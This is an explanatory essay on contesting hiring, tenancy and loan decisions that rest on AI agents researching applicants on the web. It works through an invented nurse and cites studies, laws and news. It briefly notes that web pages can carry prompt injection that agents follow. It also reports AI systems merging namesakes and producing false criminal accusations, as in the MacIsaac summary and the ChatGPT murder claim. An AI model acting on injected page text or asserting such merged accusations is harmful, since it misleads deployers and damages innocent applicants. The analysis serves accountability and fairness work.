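# Contesting decisions when AI agents research applicants, tenants and borrowers on the open web

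## How an AI agent researches an applicant, tenant or borrower

Employers, landlords and lenders have long checked applicants through references, credit files and, more recently, web searches. AI systems can now do the searching. A *screening agent* is a system built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that searches the web, opens pages and reports on a person for a decision about a job, home or loan. The employer, landlord or lender that uses the agent is the *deployer*, and a company that sells or runs it for deployers is a *vendor*. The agent's report is a *dossier*, which can be a summary, list of findings, score or recommendation about one person.

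Four laws matter most here. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) governs reports on people for credit, employment, housing and similar decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age and entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets stricter requirements for *high-risk systems*, including AI that evaluates job candidates or creditworthiness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, including access and correction, and limits purely automated decisions.

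An invented applicant will serve as the test case throughout. Ana Silva, a nurse, applies for a job, a flat and a car loan, and each deployer has an agent look her up. The agent opens four pages:

- her entry in the nursing register, which correctly shows a valid licence;
- a news report of a fraud conviction, which concerns a different Ana Silva;
- a nine-year-old news report of a charge against Ana herself, which a court later dismissed;
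- an anonymous post accusing her of theft.

### From a name to a decision

The agent works in a loop, choosing each action based on everything it has retrieved so far. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the loop to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of one page. Yu and colleagues studied general research tasks, but most of the errors they catalogued also apply to research on people.

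*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes in detail an open-source prototype of an agent that researches people. The prototype does adverse-media screening, the search for negative news about customers that banks carry out under anti-money-laundering rules. It is a research system, so it shows how such an agent can work but is not evidence of how many banks use one.

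The deployer begins by supplying identifying details. This prototype requires only a name, and a date of birth or known affiliation is optional. This is a source of error, because an agent with only a name has little to tell two Ana Silvas apart. *mimeo* (2026), a pipeline that collects the public work of a named expert, first runs one web search and prompts a model to judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, and an unattended run stops. A screening agent could add the same check with little extra work, though for people with little public presence, one search may not find the namesakes.

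Next the model writes queries. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, distinguishes parallel planning, where the agent sends independent queries together, sequential planning, where each query depends on earlier results, and tree-based planning, where the agent explores several branches and prunes them. The *mimeo* pipeline plans in parallel, with 27 query templates spread over eight searches. The usual error at this step is a vague query that the agent repeats almost unchanged after it has failed. A worse error can occur when the agent researches people. If an applicant has a common name, a template that pairs the name with "fraud" will tend to find a fraud case involving someone with that name. In a sequential plan, the first result also shapes later queries, so an agent that has found the namesake's conviction may well spend its next few searches on her trial.

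Then the agent chooses among the results. It commonly receives ten per query, the setting used in both the prototype and *DeepPlanner* (2025), a method for training research agents to plan. The agent never sees anything the search engine ranks lower. When more than 25 sources remain, *mimeo* has a model score each for how central it is to the person's public record and keeps the top ones. That rule makes sense for a famous economist, but for a nurse with hardly any public record it could easily place a crime story above a line in a register. Some agents read only the snippets and skip the pages, an error that Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. A snippet of the old report on Ana would show the charge and little else.

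Opening a page can fail too. Links break, tools cannot process some formats, and many sites block automated visitors with a CAPTCHA. The prototype logs any page it cannot parse and leaves it out of the score. This is reasonable, but it means that an official register behind a CAPTCHA drops out while an open forum post stays in, and Ana loses the one page in her favour. Even when a page opens, the model may not receive all of it. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* passes on a summary of the passages relevant to the query. The prototype cuts documents into chunks of 500 or 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and retrieves those closest to the question, so it can miss a correction at the foot of an article. Some pages also contain text that the agent follows as an instruction when it should assess it as content, which is called prompt injection.

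The agent must now make an *identity match*, the judgment that a page is about the applicant and not a namesake. For each document, the prototype asks the model "how confident are you that this document describes a person named [NAME]?" Taken literally, this is the wrong question, because a page about a namesake also fits the description. A model would be correct to answer with full confidence for the report of the fraud conviction, which does describe a person named Ana Silva. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that their system may merge people who share a name.

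The model then answers two more questions about each document, rating from 0 to 1 how negative the description is and how risky the reported activity is. The software averages the answers to each question across documents. Finally, it prompts the model to score how risky it would be to do business with the person and to justify the score in writing.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the model rates Ana's risk at 0 for the licence entry, 0.9 for the fraud conviction, 0.6 for the old charge and 0.5 for the anonymous post. The mean is 0.5. It falls to 0.37 without the namesake's page, and to 0.25 without the dismissed charge as well, so half of Ana's apparent risk comes from another woman's crime and a case that a court dismissed. The prototype does not weight this average by the identity score, which the model considers only at the final verdict, and it does not discount old material. Its instruction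 to use only explicitly stated information guards against invention but does not help Ana, because the old report contains the charge and not the dismissal.

Agents also introduce errors when they write the dossier. An agent may ignore a contradiction between sources and use whichever it found first, or fill a gap in the evidence with a claim that no page supports. These errors are hard for the dossier's reader to notice. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by eight models on hard search puzzles and found that small early errors often led to fluent but wrong answers. The most common root cause, at 27.2%, was mismanagement of candidate answers, the possibilities an agent is considering while it searches. The puzzles were not background checks, but keeping two possible Ana Silvas apart is a similar task. Because the collection contains only failures,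 it doesn't provide an error rate.

In the last step, a person may read the dossier and decide, or software may reject everyone below a set score. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* illustrates how automatic rejection can go wrong, although the organisation tested CV scoring and not web research. In early 2026 it submitted identical CVs for identical legal jobs through the recruitment platform Talenteria and got scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. It then set a rejection threshold of 6, within that range. The filter also applied the threshold inconsistently, rejecting some technical candidates who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Talenteria replied that it has since updated its models and scoring, that recruiters can now override scores, and that employers should not decide on the score alone.

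### What changes from a search by hand

Employers were rejecting applicants over web searches well before AI agents existed. Maurer (2016) reported in *HR Weeds Out Applicants Through Public Social Searches* that 36% of employers surveyed by the Society for Human Resource Management said they had rejected a candidate in 2015 because of something they found on public social media or through an online search. The people doing those searches could confuse applicants with others who shared their name or rely on old news, as an agent can.

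The most obvious difference between an agent and a human researcher is cost. A busy recruiter might look at the first page of results for a few finalists. In the runs that Liang and colleagues collected, the average number of searches and page visits ranged from 7.4 for one model to 65.9 for another, and software can repeat that for every applicant. An agent can also find material that a name search would miss. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model removed the identifying details from profiles of known people, and agents then searched the web to work out who each person was. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an ordinary background check could extend to old pseudonymous accounts.

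The deployer also sees less of the evidence than someone who searches by hand. A hand search for "Ana Silva" returns several people with that name, perhaps with photographs and home towns, so the searcher can tell that the name is common. A dossier may describe only one of them, a woman with a fraud conviction. However, while a hand search usually leaves only a browser history, an agent can keep a *reading record*, a stored log of its searches and the pages it received, with copies of those pages as they were at the time. Whether anyone keeps one depends largely on who runs the agent.

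### Three arrangements

In the first arrangement, a vendor sells screening as a product. The vendor chooses the queries and the matching rules, and the deployer sees only the finished dossier. Ferretly, a US company, checks applicants' posts, photographs and memes across several platforms. It generally alerts the employer when it is at least 70% confident that the material belongs to the applicant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Your digital past is now part of the job interview* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. Because 70% is a minimum, at most 30% of alerts, and probably fewer, concern the wrong person if the confidence figures are accurate. If they are inaccurate, the error rate can't be inferred from the threshold. The staffing firm 4 Corner Resources misread the threshold when it concluded that roughly 3 in 10 alerts could concern the wrong person.

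Whitebridge, a Lithuanian vendor, sells AI-written reports on people's online presence. In a complaint to the Lithuanian data-protection authority, the privacy organisation noyb (2025) objected that the company promotes the reports for hiring decisions. The organisation alleges that the reports on two complainants carried warnings for "sexual nudity" and "dangerous political content" but contained nothing to justify either warning (The Record, *European AI company's 'reputation reports' are inaccurate and illegal, watchdog claims*). The company replied that it uses only publicly available sources, acts only at a client's request and deletes reports after 30 days.

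In the second arrangement, the deployer runs its own agent by connecting a language model to a search service and writing its own questions. The adverse-media prototype shows that this takes little, since it works with either commercial models or models on the deployer's own machines. The deployer controls the identifying details, the threshold and the record of what the agent read, so it can't blame a vendor for them.

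In the third and most casual arrangement, a recruiter or landlord types a name into a general-purpose assistant and asks what it can find. There is no fixed list of questions or matching threshold, and the only log may be one employee's chat history. The assistant may also answer from its training data, without a web page to support the claim. A Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him read that he had murdered two of his children. The story was false but included true details such as the city of his birth, according to Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results*. He knew at once that it was wrong, but the accurate details would have given a landlord checking him a reason to believe the rest.

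Some cases are harder to classify. Manatal, the other platform that Privacy International tested, offers "candidate enrichment", which builds profiles of applicants from public social-media data. The recruiter works in the employer's own account, but Manatal's software gathers the data, so this is a vendor product. An employer that licenses a general-purpose assistant and has staff run the same written prompt on every applicant has moved from the third arrangement to the second.

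### Use in hiring, renting and lending

The evidence is strongest for hiring, but it is patchy even there. In a June 2026 survey of US hiring managers by Resume Genius, a CV-software firm, 87% said they use AI somewhere in recruitment and 35% said they use it for "background checks and verification", while 20% said their organisation does not tell candidates about it. The firm gives its sample as 1,500 in one place and 1,000 in another. More importantly, the 35% covers both open-web research and tasks such as checking a degree, so it is at best an upper limit on the use of screening agents. *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that more than 95% of US employers run background checks, a growing share of them with automated systems, but this figure has the same limitation.

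Better evidence of web research comes from reporting on Ferretly, whose reported clients include Deloitte, Ally Financial and the advertising agency BBDO. Such checks used to be for executives, but some clients now run them on every customer-facing hire. The president of 4 Corner Resources says questions about online presence have become routine even for warehouse and call-centre jobs. That is only one man's experience, but it fits the reporting. The largest figure in circulation comes from Ferretly's rival Fama, which claims to have produced more than 45 million reports for over 3,600 customers, according to Cyprus Mail. Whitebridge claimed 560,000 reports by August 2025 but did not say how many went to employers. Job seekers are suing the hiring platform Eightfold over reports allegedly drawn in part from social-media profiles, which the company denies scraping, according to *Job seekers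 are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026).

Landlords rely heavily on automated screening, which draws mostly on databases. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Rental Housing* (2025), tenant-screening tools typically assemble credit and criminal history, employment and income checks, and records of rent payments and evictions. The report does not list open-web research. The way landlords treat the output of these tools does carry over to AI agents. CRE Daily's *AI Tenant Screening Worsens Housing Access, Discrimination* cites a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity, which found that two-thirds of landlords use screening tools and 37% rely solely on the recommendation. Renters seldom know who screened them. In TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), only 3% named a screening company, and 76% wrongly named their landlord or property manager.

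The use of agents is least documented in lending. CDO Magazine's *GAO Flags Oversight Gaps in AI-Powered Property Tech* (2025) reports that most US mortgage lenders rely on systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed buyers of home loans. The closest documented practice to a screening agent is adverse-media screening, which banks use to check whether a customer is a criminal, not whether she will repay a car loan. The third arrangement, in which a loan officer or landlord types a name into an assistant, is even harder to measure because they have no reason to report it. An agent is therefore most likely to be reading about Ana today for her job application, and the car loan is the most speculative of her three applications.

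## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Suppose a hospital rejects Ana because its AI agent found a fraud conviction belonging to a different Ana Silva. She could easily prove the mistake, but only if she learns of it and someone will listen. *Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to learn of, examine, challenge and change a decision or its basis.

Researchers disagree about how much the word "contestability" should cover. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Some respondents treated contestability as a principle in its own right, and others as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, take a broad view, in which a system should be open to human intervention from its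 design onwards. They recommend practices such as debate with affected groups during development and outside oversight afterwards.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, prefer a narrow definition: information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They argue that the broad view combines two tasks that need different information. Experts have to show that a system is reliable enough to use on everyone, whereas a layperson has to be able to show that one decision was wrong. That is a good reason to focus on individual decisions. But information alone is not enough, because Ana could have a complete file and nobody to send it to.

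A legal right to contest can also take several forms. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) sorts them along two axes. One runs from precise rules, such as a 30-day deadline for an answer, to open standards, such as a duty to investigate "reasonably." The other runs from procedural rights, such as a right to have the hospital hear Ana's objection, to substantive rights, such as a right to have it disregard another woman's conviction. If Ana had only the procedural right, the hospital could hear her objection and reject her again.

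### Five conditions

The submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied describe contesting a decision as a series of steps, from learning of it to receiving a new one. For someone an agent has researched, contesting requires five conditions, and each can hold while the next fails.

1. Ana knows that the hospital used an agent. Suppose her rejection letter mentions one. If the hospital won't show her the results, she can only guess which page counted against her.
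2. She sees the material, meaning the dossier and the pages behind it. Suppose someone kept a reading record and the hospital sends her everything. She spots the namesake at once, but the vendor has no procedure for corrections and tells her to complain to the newspaper, whose article is accurate.
3. She can correct the material. Suppose the vendor accepts her date of birth as proof and amends the dossier. The hospital has already decided on the old version, and nobody there will reopen the case.
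4. She reaches a reviewer with the power to change the outcome. Suppose the head of nursing reads the amended dossier and agrees that the rejection was a mistake. The job went to someone else last week.
5. She gets the answer while the job is still open.

An organisation can appear to meet the fourth condition without actually meeting it. Alfrink and colleagues point out that a human reviewer is a poor safeguard if they lack the authority to reverse the decision or can see only what the system supplied. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that the reviewer should be impartial, work to a defined timeline and have a guaranteed right to see the record. The reviewer also needs a standard to apply. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, counts an appeal without clear criteria for success as a failure of contestation in itself.

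ProPublica (2026) reported a case that failed at this point. A Colorado accountant found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report, which cut her score by about 85 points. She had a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible, but all three major US credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. When she tried again with the letter enclosed, TransUnion sent a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her.

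### Related ideas

Explanation and contestability are different, though people often use the terms as if they meant the same thing. In Stewart's example, a person told that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation but can't check the score. A person can also contest a decision without an explanation. If the hospital sent Ana the four pages without saying how it weighed them, she could still prove that one is about somebody else.

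Stewart also compared the effects of evidence and explanations in 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Claimants who obtained at least partial evidence about the system won or settled 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who obtained none. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. These figures can't show how much access would help Ana, because lawyers tend to decline cases they cannot prove. Also, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims, so he may have counted some claimants as having evidence because their cases were strong.

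Another related idea is recourse, which means advice on how to get a better result next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) explains that recourse assumes the decision was right, while contestation starts from the possibility that it was wrong. If a woman is rejected over a fraud conviction she doesn't have, advice to avoid fraud convictions doesn't help her.

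Transparency about a system does not guarantee an appeal. The hospital could publish its vendor's name, test results and search queries and still refuse to hear from Ana. It could also keep all of that secret but show her the dossier and reopen her case. Accuracy is also separate from contestability. A dossier with three mistakes is contestable if Ana can get them fixed in time, but a flawless one is not if nobody outside the hospital can see it.

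An agent that mixes up people who share a name equally often in every ethnic group is fair by one common measure, even if none of the people it misidentifies can appeal. Even with a good appeals process, an agent can make more mistakes about some groups, whose members then have to appeal more often.

Human oversight is different from the ability to contest a decision. A recruiter may read every dossier carefully but never hear from an applicant, so she has little reason to doubt the fraud report. Or software may reject Ana with no human involved, but a manager is available to reconsider. The GDPR's right to contest covers only decisions made solely by automated means.

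### What Ana can dispute

The four pages about Ana call for different challenges, and the type of challenge determines what evidence she needs.

| What Ana disputes | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The anonymous post accuses her of theft | Evidence about the alleged theft |
| An identity match | The fraud conviction belongs to another Ana Silva | A date of birth, address or photograph |
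| An inference | The agent concludes from the old charge that she is dishonest | The court's dismissal |
| The relevance of a true fact | The hospital knows about the dismissal but counts the charge anyway | An argument about what the job requires |
| The rule applied | The hospital rejects everyone above a set risk score | A change of policy, or a law against the rule |

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish disputing a decision-maker's beliefs from disputing its norms. If the hospital wants honest nurses and Ana shows that she is honest, its own standards require it to reverse the decision. Disputes about facts, identity matches and inferences concern beliefs, while disputes about rules concern norms. A dispute about relevance can be either kind. If the hospital wrongly thinks that dismissed charges predict theft, Ana can dispute that belief. If it refuses to employ anyone who has ever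 faced a charge, regardless of what the charge predicts, she is disputing its rule.

Freiesleben and colleagues discuss data errors, including records about a namesake, and show that wrong data is grounds for reversing a decision when the same model would decide differently with the corrected data. In the earlier illustration, removing the namesake's conviction lowered Ana's average risk from 0.5 to 0.37, and removing the dismissed charge as well lowered it to 0.25. If the hospital rejects anyone above 0.4, correcting the identity error is enough to avoid rejection. If the limit is 0.3, she also needs the old charge removed. She therefore needs to see every page that counted against her, not just the worst one. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people test the model with corrected information.

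A person can also challenge an inference when equally good models disagree. Suppose four out of ten such models would accept Ana and six would reject her. Whichever answer is right, at least four of the models are wrong, so if the hospital picked one of the ten at random, there is at least a 40% chance that it picked a wrong one. This reasoning, also from Freiesleben and colleagues, assumes that the information about Ana is correct and that the hospital has no good reason to prefer its own model.

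Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they require only the former for contestability. The distinction matters most for the anonymous post. Ana can hardly prove that she has never stolen anything, but she can point out that the accusation has no named author and no supporting evidence, which should be enough to trigger a review.

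### The argument for a right to contest

Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right modelled on due process, the principle that people should get fair procedures when an authority makes a serious decision about them. Drawing on this literature, the main argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. Being refused a job, home or loan can seriously harm a person.
2. Screening agents make mistakes about individuals that a deployer often can't detect from the dossier.
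3. The applicant often has the evidence that would expose the mistake.
4. The deployer has little reason to ask for it.
5. Anyone who makes such serious decisions about others owes them a fair chance to correct mistakes, unless the cost is out of proportion.
6. Therefore, deployers owe applicants a chance to contest, unless the cost is out of proportion.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the next two describe Ana's situation well. How well the fourth holds depends on who is deciding. A landlord with thirty applicants loses almost nothing by rejecting a good one, but a hospital short of nurses has its own reason to check.

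Most of the disagreement is about the fifth. The US Constitution requires a chance to contest many government decisions, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* explains, but a private landlord exercises no public power. Stewart replies that US law already requires private firms to give notice and handle disputes in some of these areas, that applicants have few alternatives, and that corrections also benefit the organisation. These laws show that the duty is familiar, but they don't show that it is justified. The lack of alternatives is a better reason, especially if many employers buy from the same vendor and one wrong match affects Ana's applications to several of them.

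Another argument for the fifth premise doesn't depend on how often agents err. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* treats respect for people's dignity as a reason to let them contest decisions, separate from correcting errors. That paper is about courts, though, and the dignity argument seems weaker when the decision-maker is someone letting out a spare room.

The fifth premise applies to human decisions as well as AI ones. National Australia Bank similarly argued in its submission to the Australian consultation that accountability should be the same for both. That seems right, because a recruiter who searches by hand and finds the wrong Ana Silva owes the applicant the same hearing as one who uses an AI agent.

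### Objections and evidence from disputes

One objection to disclosure is that it helps people game the screening, but how much it helps depends on what the deployer discloses. A list of the pages that the agent read gives Ana little to exploit, since she can't rewrite the nursing register or a newspaper's archive. Details of how the agent weighs pages would be more useful to someone who wanted to plant flattering ones. Stewart proposes letting rejected people resubmit their case with altered details to see whether the result changes, with a limit of 50 queries so that they can't map the whole system. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could inspect material that a company has good reason to keep secret. Stewart also warns that companies might cheat by making a system behave better in tests than in use.

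Another objection, that hardly anyone uses such rights, is weak because people can't dispute a report they have never seen. The background-check company GoodHire advertises a dispute rate of 0.085% as a sign of accuracy. In The Real Deal's *The Problem With Tenant Screening Reports* (2022), Ariel Nelson of the National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, criticises similar figures from tenant-screening companies because many people don't know that they can object.

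More people find errors to dispute when they get help checking their files. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 1,001 volunteers went through their credit reports with an assistant. Of these, 262 (26%) reported at least one material error, and 206 of the 262 (79%) had a report changed, according to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*. Credit reports differ from background checks, but the large gap between that 26% and the low dispute rates for background checks suggests that those rates are low partly because few people look. CBS News' *Some credit report errors never get fixed* reports that the FTC later followed up with 121 participants whose disputes were unresolved, and only 37 accepted that the disputed information was correct.

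Low use of the right to contest is a reason to add other protections, and Kaminski and Urban want the individual right to work alongside system-wide regulation. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems, and *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues for class actions because AI lets companies automate decisions at scale. Collective action suits cases where a matching method mistakes thousands of people for someone else. It would help Ana less, because the dispute over her dismissed charge depends on her own court record.

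The cost objection is more serious, and credit reporting shows why. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counts about 3.9 million complaints about the three largest credit bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025. About 52% of the complaints the agency forwarded to the credit bureaus concerned errors or investigations that consumers said they had already tried to resolve with the company. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes over 38 million items in 2021, or about 222,000 items per worker. That is nearly 900 every working day, which leaves about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has added staff since.

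The bureaus blame much of the volume on credit-repair firms that file illegitimate complaints for paying customers, and the CFPB notes that AI agents create further demands. But volume doesn't fully explain the drop in complaints resolved in the consumer's favour. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% that way in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, while TransUnion's rate roughly halved. Equifax, which had just entered a settlement with the CFPB over its handling of disputes, showed no similar fall. The declines coincided with deep cuts to the CFPB's work, which suggests that companies do less when they don't expect enforcement. A change in the mix of complaints may explain some of the fall, since TransUnion says it now redirects poorly documented third-party complaints to another channel.

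Deployers can limit the cost by reviewing only objections that come with some evidence, such as a date of birth that doesn't match. Most corrections may still not change the outcome. PERC (2017), a US research organisation, reported that errors had pushed 2.2% of participants in the FTC's study and 0.5% in its own into a worse credit tier. But one complaint can reveal a fault that affects many people, so a review can benefit far more people than the one who asked for it. The burden also depends on the deployer's size. Adobe warned the Australian government that compulsory internal reviews could be hard on small businesses.

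Finally, a review can succeed too late. US screening companies have 30 days to reinvestigate, and The Markup's *What Can You Do If Your Tenant Background Report Is Wrong* (2020) warns that the landlord may have let the flat to someone else by then. Complaints through the CFPB are no quicker. In the latest months its report covers, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to respond. The delay does less damage when what was refused isn't scarce. A lender can still approve Ana's car loan a month later, and a large hospital may have another nursing post. For the flat, the best solution is to show her the findings before refusing her, since she could disprove the identity match in minutes with her date of birth.

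Defenders of the right can reply that a late correction to a credit file at least helps with the next application, if the bureau keeps it. A correction helps less when agents search the open web, because the report of the other Ana Silva's conviction stays online and the next landlord's agent can make the same mistake.

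## Whether a web page is about the right person

The news report of the fraud conviction is accurate. It can hurt Ana only if an agent decides that it is about her.

### Comparing the details

An agent starts an identity match with the details it has about the person. Ana's application form gives the hospital her full name, date of birth, address, licence number and work history, but the hospital may pass only her name and city to the agent. Some employers keep dates of birth out of hiring to avoid any suspicion of age discrimination, but a date of birth is one of the best ways to tell namesakes apart.

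The agent then looks for the same details on the page. A court report in a local newspaper might give a name, an age, a town and perhaps an occupation. The age doesn't settle the year of birth, since a woman who was 41 when the article appeared in March 2019 could have been born in 1977 or 1978. If the agent misses the article's date, it can infer very little from her age.

Next the agent compares the two sets of details. Each detail can agree, conflict or be missing from one side. Different dates of birth nearly rule out a match, unless one was mistyped. Different addresses are much weaker evidence, because people move, and different surnames can be too, because a woman may have changed hers when she married. Agreement on a rarer detail is stronger evidence, so a shared former employer counts for more than a shared city. A missing detail is usually no evidence either way.

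Finally, the agent decides whether the page is about the right person, and it must be able to answer "can't tell". *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources. Its standard prompt allows only two answers and instructs the model to treat the records as the same entity unless it finds a contradiction. This makes some sense for sanctions data, where software has already shortlisted likely pairs and a missed match can be expensive. It would be a terrible rule for Ana, because pages that reveal less about their subject would match more people. An article that gives no age or occupation contains nothing to contradict, so it would match every Ana Silva in the city.

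### How much a matching detail proves

Suppose 20 people in Ana's area, including Ana, have the same name, and exactly one of them has a fraud conviction. If a page reporting the conviction gives only the name and the area, and nothing else makes one of the 20 more likely than another, the probability that it is about Ana is 1/20, or 5%.

Now suppose the page also gives a birth year that matches Ana's. If a random namesake has a 2% chance of sharing that year, then on average 19 × 0.02 = 0.38 of the other 19 women would match too. The probability that the page is about Ana is therefore 1/(1 + 0.38), or about 72%. More generally, if N people share the name and a random namesake has a chance m of fitting the extra details, the probability is 1/(1 + (N − 1) × m).

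| Details on the page that match Ana, besides name and area | Chance that a random namesake fits | Probability that the page is about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% |
| An age, which allows two birth years | 4% | 57% |
| A birth year | 2% | 72% |
| A birth year, and an occupation that 3% of namesakes share | 0.06% | 99% |

A 72% match would clear the 70% threshold at which the vendor Ferretly generally alerts employers, but it leaves a 28% chance that the page is about another woman. The last row also depends on the two details being independent. Birth year and graduation year are not independent, because most people born in the same year graduate at about the same time, so an agent that treats them as separate evidence will be overconfident.

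The probability depends heavily on N, which the agent usually doesn't know. If the story comes from a national newspaper that names no town, and 2,000 people in the country are called Ana Silva, the matching birth year raises the probability to only about 2%. A good agent would also use evidence from other pages. A nurse convicted of fraud could well lose her licence, so Ana's valid entry in the nursing register is some evidence that the convicted woman is someone else.

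### Ten thousand applicants

Small error rates produce many false accusations when few applicants have an adverse page about them. Suppose an agent screens 10,000 applicants, of whom 1%, or 100, have such a page. It detects 95% of those and wrongly attaches a namesake's adverse page to 2% of everyone else. That gives 95 true flags and 198 false ones (2% of 9,900), so only about a third of the flags are correct. The vendor could still truthfully say that its agent avoids this mistake for 98% of applicants who have no adverse page. Cutting the false-match rate to 0.2% would reduce the false flags to about 20 and make 83% of flags correct.

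An agent can reach a rate of 2% without being careless. If one applicant in five has a namesake with bad press, and the agent confuses the two 10% of the time, it will mistake 2% of all applicants for someone else.

The errors also fall mostly on people with common names. If all 198 false flags went to the 10% of clean applicants with the most common names, one in five of them would get one. Surnames are less varied among Hispanic and Asian Americans than among white Americans, so the rate of false flags would probably differ by ethnicity too.

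### How a summary hides the mistake

Suppose Ana's dossier says, "Ana Silva is a registered nurse. In 2019 she was convicted of fraud." A recruiter who clicks on both links will find real pages that describe the nurse and the conviction. The only mistake is the word "she", because the two pages are about different people.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed how easily language models combine people who share a name into one biography. They took 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by several people (4.6 on average), and gave models the five passages that a search returned for each name. The models had to write a biography from those passages and cite them. One wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football coach's year of death. The models merged people even though the passages' titles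 often identified which person they were about.

Standard accuracy tests miss biographies that mix facts about different people, because they check each claim separately. Chiang and Lee grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checked the whole group against one person's Wikipedia page. Human annotators scored 100 biographies per model. The score for Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, fell from 94.8% under the old method to 78.4% under the new one. Its biographies appeared to describe one person but drew on facts about an average of 1.7 people. ChatGPT's score fell only from 98.3% to 92.1%, mostly because it wrote separate biographies for separate people.

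These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's agents perform. But checking claims one by one is still flawed, and the same flaw could affect *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a test of AI tools that find people for recruiters and sales teams. The team behind the top-scoring tool helped produce the test. It splits a request into criteria, such as working at Google and living near San Francisco, and uses web search to check each person against every criterion. A profile that merges two people could pass if one works at Google and the other lives near San Francisco.

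Wikipedia also sorts its pages by person, which nobody has done for the open web. A dossier could partly compensate by listing, beside each finding, which of the applicant's details matched the page and which were missing from it. The recruiter would then see that the fraud report matched Ana only on name and city.

### The cancelled concert

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of an AI summary at the top of Google's search results. The summary falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault and other crimes and was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac said the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025).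 The First Nation publicly apologised and called the cancellation a case of mistaken identity caused by an "AI-assisted search", according to Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*.

MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He argued that the company should be no less liable for its software's false statements than for a human spokesperson's, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. In December MacIsaac said that Google had apologised, but in his statement of claim he said that it never did. He dropped the case on 29 July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so the court never ruled on who is liable when an AI summary merges two people.

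The case is worrying because the two people should have been easy to tell apart. MacIsaac has won Juno Awards and has been in the news for decades, so there was plenty of information to compare, and the reports mention only a surname and a region in common. Luckily, the organisers confronted him with the summary, so he knew what to deny. If a hospital rejected Ana without telling her why, she wouldn't know what to dispute.

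### Tests of AI matching

The study of the adverse-media prototype is the closest published test of a screening agent. Chernakov and colleagues ran it on people from four groups: prolific computer scientists, chosen because they are unlikely to have bad press; holders of prominent public office; people on financial regulators' watchlists; and people under US sanctions. The agent gave each person a final risk score from 0 to 1. These are the average scores with three different models:

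| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Office holders | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned people | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

All three models rank the groups in the expected order, and the gap between scientists and sanctioned people is large. But the study doesn't report how many people were in each group, or how often the agent used a page about the wrong person. Averages can also look right when a few people have been badly wronged.

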